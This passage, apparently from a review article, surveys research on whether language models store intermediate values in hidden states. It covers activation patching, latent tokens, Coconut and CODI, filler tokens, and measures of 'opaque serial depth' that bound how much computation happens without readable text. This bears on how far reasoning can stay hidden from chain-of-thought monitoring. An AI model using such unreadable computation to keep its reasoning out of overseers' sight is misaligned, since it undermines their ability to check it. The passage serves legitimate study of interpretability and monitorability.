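Patches from results did far worse than patches from verbs, though they should have worked best if hidden states mainly stored the values in the text. Mehrafarin and colleagues infer that words carry richer information about the solution than numbers do.

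The outputs after patching suggest a simpler explanation, that the hidden state of a verb may do little more than switch the model back to step-by-step reasoning, so that it solves the problem in a newly written trace. Patches from verbs often made Llama write out a full solution, despite the instruction not to show any steps. Across all kinds of token, such full solutions were correct 62.5% of the time. When the patched model gave only a final number, it was correct 10.8% of the time, hardly better than the 8.7% it scored without a patch. Patches from the first quarter of a trace, when the model has computed very little, also succeeded more often than patches from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0%).

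There is also some sign of stored results. Among outputs that consisted only of a final number, patches from the last quarter of the trace gave the correct answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% for the first quarter. When the researchers replaced successful patches with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7% still produced the correct answer. This shows that the content of the hidden state matters, but it could be a solution or just a tendency to write out steps. Patching in a verb from the trace of a different question would help distinguish these.

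## Hidden vectors in place of text, and how much can go unwritten

Zhu and colleagues' hypothesis implies that the form of a stored value shouldn't matter much. They tested this by replacing written numbers with vectors. They use the term "latent token" for a position that holds a vector instead of readable text.

### Storing a number as a vector

The vector has ten positions for each digit of the number, and each digit switches one of its ten positions from 0 to 1. This is how the encoding works for 349:

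| Digit | Positions reserved for it | Position switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Units: 9 | 0–9 | 9 |
| Tens: 4 | 10–19 | 14 |
| Hundreds: 3 | 20–29 | 23 |

For the grid problem, the vectors have 50 positions, enough for five digits, so the two leading zeros of 00349 also set positions 30 and 40 to one. For multiplication, they have 20 positions, ten for the digit and ten for the carry. A whole line such as "7*8=56, digit 8, carry 5" becomes one vector with two ones.

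A linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant, converts these 20 or 50 numbers into the format the model uses for ordinary tokens. A second linear layer converts the model's last hidden state back into 20 or 50 numbers between 0 and 1, which are its prediction of the next vector. Training compares each of them with the correct value by means of binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

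Here y is the correct value, 0 or 1, and p is the model's output. The loss is close to zero when p is close to y and grows steeply as p approaches the wrong value.

On multiplication, the model was about as accurate with latent tokens as with the full text, and slightly more accurate on five-by-five-digit problems. On grids of four rows and five columns, accuracy fell by 9%. The grid vectors hold larger numbers, so Zhu and colleagues suspect a limit on how much a model can compute between one token and the next.

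The researchers designed the encoding and gave the model the correct vector at every latent position during training, so the result shows that a value's encoding can change, but not that models invent hidden variables on their own. The multiplication trace also keeps a lot of text. For 8493 × 7, it has four latent tokens followed by 59451 in ordinary digits, and the additions at the end are still written out. The grid trace is a purer test because all its totals are vectors.

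Zhu and colleagues overwrote values only in written traces, so it isn't clear that the model uses every hidden vector. The shortcut errors they found showed that a model can fail to use a correct, readable value.

### Leaving values out

To find the limit they suspected, the researchers shortened the trace for 5 × 5 grids by merging neighbouring latent tokens, so that the table held nine totals, in three rows of three, instead of 25. The model then had to perform up to three compare-and-add operations between tokens instead of one. In the paper's example grid, if the trace left out the totals 20 and 56, the model would have to work out both from the 15 in the corner before it could compute the 117.

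They also trained a separate probe for each layer to predict each vector from the hidden states at the token before it. A prediction counted as correct only if the whole vector was right. The probes couldn't predict the next value from the early layers, and accuracy rose rapidly only around layer 20 of 28. The pattern was similar for the full and the shortened tables. If the model finishes a total that late, few layers remain for another calculation that depends on it. But probes can miss values, so the model may have computed the total earlier.

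Shortening the table lowered accuracy considerably. Accuracy barely fell for totals with one or two digits but dropped to near zero for larger ones. Zhu and colleagues explain that small numbers are easier to calculate, so the model can handle the extra work.

But large totals are also deeper in the grid. In the example, only four of the 25 totals are below 100, and all four are within two moves of the top left corner. The model has few numbers to add there, and along the edges it has nothing to compare. So the experiment can't separate the size of a number from the length of the calculation behind it. Grids of single-digit numbers could separate the two, because a path through a 5 × 5 grid has nine cells and would total at most 81.

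### Theorems about serial problems

There are theoretical reasons to expect a limit of this kind, because a long chain of dependent steps will not fit into a fixed number of layers.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Zhiyuan Li and colleagues describe a computation as a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT. If the number of gates, T, grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input, a transformer of fixed depth can compute the circuit's output by writing a number of tokens proportional to T.

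Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, prove a similar theorem for more general calculations, using a construction close to the variable hypothesis. At each step, attention looks up the earlier results that the next operation needs, and the model performs the operation and writes the result as a token. They prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them or that a trained model works this way.

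Zhu and colleagues summarise *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (Lijie Chen and colleagues, 2024) as showing that tasks that chain together more steps than the model has layers are exponentially harder without a CoT.

### Measuring the limit

Such theorems describe how difficulty grows with problem size. To measure how much a particular model can do in one pass, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined opaque serial depth. They represent the model as a circuit of basic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count the operations on the longest path from one readable point to the next. Operations that can run at the same time count as one. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums.

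Strictly, the definition refers to the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody knows how to find that circuit for a large network, so the researchers calculated upper bounds on its depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these range from 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a slightly different way of counting depth in 2026. By its count, no open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Its rule of thumb gives a depth of roughly 2,000 for the Qwen model in the multiplication experiments.

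These figures count elementary arithmetic operations inside the network, and a useful step such as adding two totals may take many of them. In practice, models manage far fewer useful steps. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps models could manage on a puzzle in which several equally long branches extend from a central node. The model sees a shuffled list of connections and a target at the end of one branch, and must immediately name the first node on the path to it. All branches look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the connections without writing them out. Training rewarded only the final answer, and each model trained on one branch length at a time.

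| Model | Preparation | Longest silent chain |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 8 layers and 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

The test was lenient, since a model passed if it did detectably better than guessing. Enormously larger models managed only a few more steps. When models could write out the path, they solved 20-step problems, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates.

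Architecture alone doesn't explain the limit. The best models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step problems, although models trained on six, seven or eight steps learned nothing. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to trace at least 15 steps in one pass because their training included short problems as well as long ones. They conclude that the main difficulty is discovering a method from final answers alone.

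This may also apply to the shortened grids. Training supplied the nine remaining totals but not the ones in between, and the model was not first trained on the easier task of skipping a single value. With that training, it might have managed more.

### Filler tokens

Researchers have also trained models to write meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, before they answer, which improves accuracy on some tasks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model stores intermediate results in the hidden states at these filler tokens. The dots would then be variables whose values don't appear in the text.

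The objection is that a filler token adds parallel computation but hardly any serial computation. If the model computes a carry in layer 20 while processing a dot, only layers above 20 can use it at later positions, because the dot itself gives the lower layers no information about the carry.

Fillers are therefore useful when a task splits into independent parts. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman demonstrated this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) with the task of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The model can check different triples at different dots because no check depends on another.

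For the smallest Gemma 3 model, the bound on serial depth is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only eight operations. Fillers may well store values, as Zhu and colleagues argue, but a long chain of carries needs values that can be fed back into the bottom of the network.

### Feeding hidden states back into the model

In Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, the model uses its last hidden state directly as the next input instead of choosing a token. After a set number of these latent tokens, it returns to text and gives its answer. This is a form of latent reasoning, in which a model computes intermediate values without writing them down.

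Coconut's training starts with ordinary written steps and replaces them one at a time with latent tokens until no text is left. Nobody specifies what the vectors should contain, so Coconut is a better test of whether models develop hidden variables than the digit vectors are. It also lets hidden computation continue beyond a single forward pass. Redwood Research points out that 1,000 steps of Coconut would have 1,000 times the opaque serial depth of one pass.

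So far Coconut has done worse than text on arithmetic. Zhu and Sui compared both with CoLT, their method of packing reasoning steps into vectors, on a version of GSM8K, but they took the text and Coconut scores from another team's paper. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained the same base model, Llama-3.2-1B, themselves and got quite different results. They also tested CODI, which trains the model to reason both in text and in latent tokens and aligns the hidden states of the two just before the answer.

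| Method | Accuracy in Zhu and Sui | Accuracy in Dilgren and Wiegreffe |
|---|---|---|
| Written trace | 49.4% | 59.4% |
| CoLT | 45.3% | not tested |
| CODI | 13.3% | 56.0% |
| Coconut | 23.1% | 35.7% |
| No trace | not tested | 30.1% |

Text scores highest in both columns, but the other scores depend on how each team trained its models. CODI scored 13.3% in one comparison and nearly matched text in the other, so CoLT's lead over other latent methods is uncertain.

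CoLT is also only partly a latent method. Its decoder turns each vector back into text before the main model continues, so later steps still use written values. Zhu and Sui also tried a decoder based on the digit encoding from the 2025 paper, which they describe as a proof of concept. It reached only 17.4%, so an encoding that worked for long multiplication did not transfer easily to word problems.

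One possible reason for text's advantage is that choosing a token removes small errors. If a hidden state points slightly less clearly to "7" than it should, the model still writes a 7, and the next step starts from an exact digit. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, model what happens when a vector carries the error forward instead. After M steps, the expected squared error is

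(1 − L²ᴹ) / (1 − L²) × dσ²

where d is the number of dimensions, σ² is the variance of the random error that each step adds in each dimension, and L is the factor by which a step stretches existing errors. If L is above 1, the error grows exponentially. If L is below 1, it levels off. Their matching guarantee for text is true almost by definition, because it covers only errors too small to change the chosen token. Rounding a vector would have a similar effect, but Zhu and colleagues don't say whether they rounded the predicted digit vectors to zeros and ones before reusing them.

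In theory, vectors have an advantage when many calculations can run in parallel. Xu and Sato prove that the number of written steps a model needs grows with the total number of operations in a problem, while the number of latent steps grows only with the longest chain of operations that each depend on the one before. A 5 × 5 grid has 25 totals, but the totals on each diagonal depend only on earlier diagonals. Text would list the 25 values one at a time, whereas a latent model could work through the nine diagonals in one step each. Its vectors would have to hold up to five totals at once, and the proof again doesn't show that training would produce such a model. Xu and Sato also found that text has the advantage on some problems whose solutions are too hard to count exactly, because a model can estimate the number of solutions by choosing tokens at random.

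### What the latent tokens do

Early results seemed to confirm the parallel advantage. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about which category something belongs to, Coconut's reported score was 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written traces. Zou and colleagues attribute the difference to vectors' ability to keep several possible paths open.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the latent tokens contributed little to Coconut's advantage. They made the models answer before finishing their latent reasoning. On ProsQA and a similar logic test, the models almost always gave the same answer even with no latent tokens. They then trained models on identical data to answer directly, after reasoning in text, or after reasoning in latent tokens. On the logic tests, Coconut did no better than the models trained to answer directly. Its earlier advantage probably came from the training, which had shown the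 models correct reasoning steps.

Swapping latent tokens between problems supports the same conclusion. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice exam questions. With Coconut, the swap changed its accuracy only from 60.9% to 61.0%, while swapping written traces lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. But Zhang and colleagues had trained the models' latent reasoning on logic puzzles, so the model may never have learned to store anything useful about exam questions in its latent tokens.

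On arithmetic, latent tokens do affect the answer. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced one of six latent tokens with zeros. This changed roughly 10–20% of answers or more on GSM8K in several Coconut and CODI models, but mostly under 10% on commonsense questions. Changing a written step mainly affected the next step, while changing a latent token often skipped nearby steps and affected much later ones.

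Some of the vectors also contain recognisable intermediate values. In one problem, someone completes three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the task is to find the total time. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted a Coconut model's latent tokens into the words they most resembled, the two subtotals and the answer appeared in order, as 30, 40 and 70. Across the models tested, they could recover a complete correct derivation for up to 65–93% of the arithmetic problems the models answered correctly.

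In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) tested whether a model uses such values. They used CODI to train a three-layer transformer on a chain of calculations. Each step multiplies the previous result by the next number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. Starting from 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate value is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The next step gives 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves a remainder of 16 as the answer.

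Probes could read the intermediate value at the latent tokens. To test whether the model used this value, Liang and Pan gave it a wrong second number, then copied in the hidden state of the first latent token from a run with the correct number. This restored about 80% of the correct answers. The last number bypassed the latent tokens and went directly from the question to the answer. In this short calculation, the latent tokens stored a value that the model later used, much as a written variable would.

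With three steps, the model still formed both intermediate values. With four or more, probes could find only the last one or two. Liang and Pan attribute this to the arithmetic, which can make early values irrelevant. After multiplication by 25, for example, the remainder depends only on whether the previous result was odd or even. When they used a prime divisor instead, early values still mattered. The model became less accurate, and the probes could no longer find the intermediate values.
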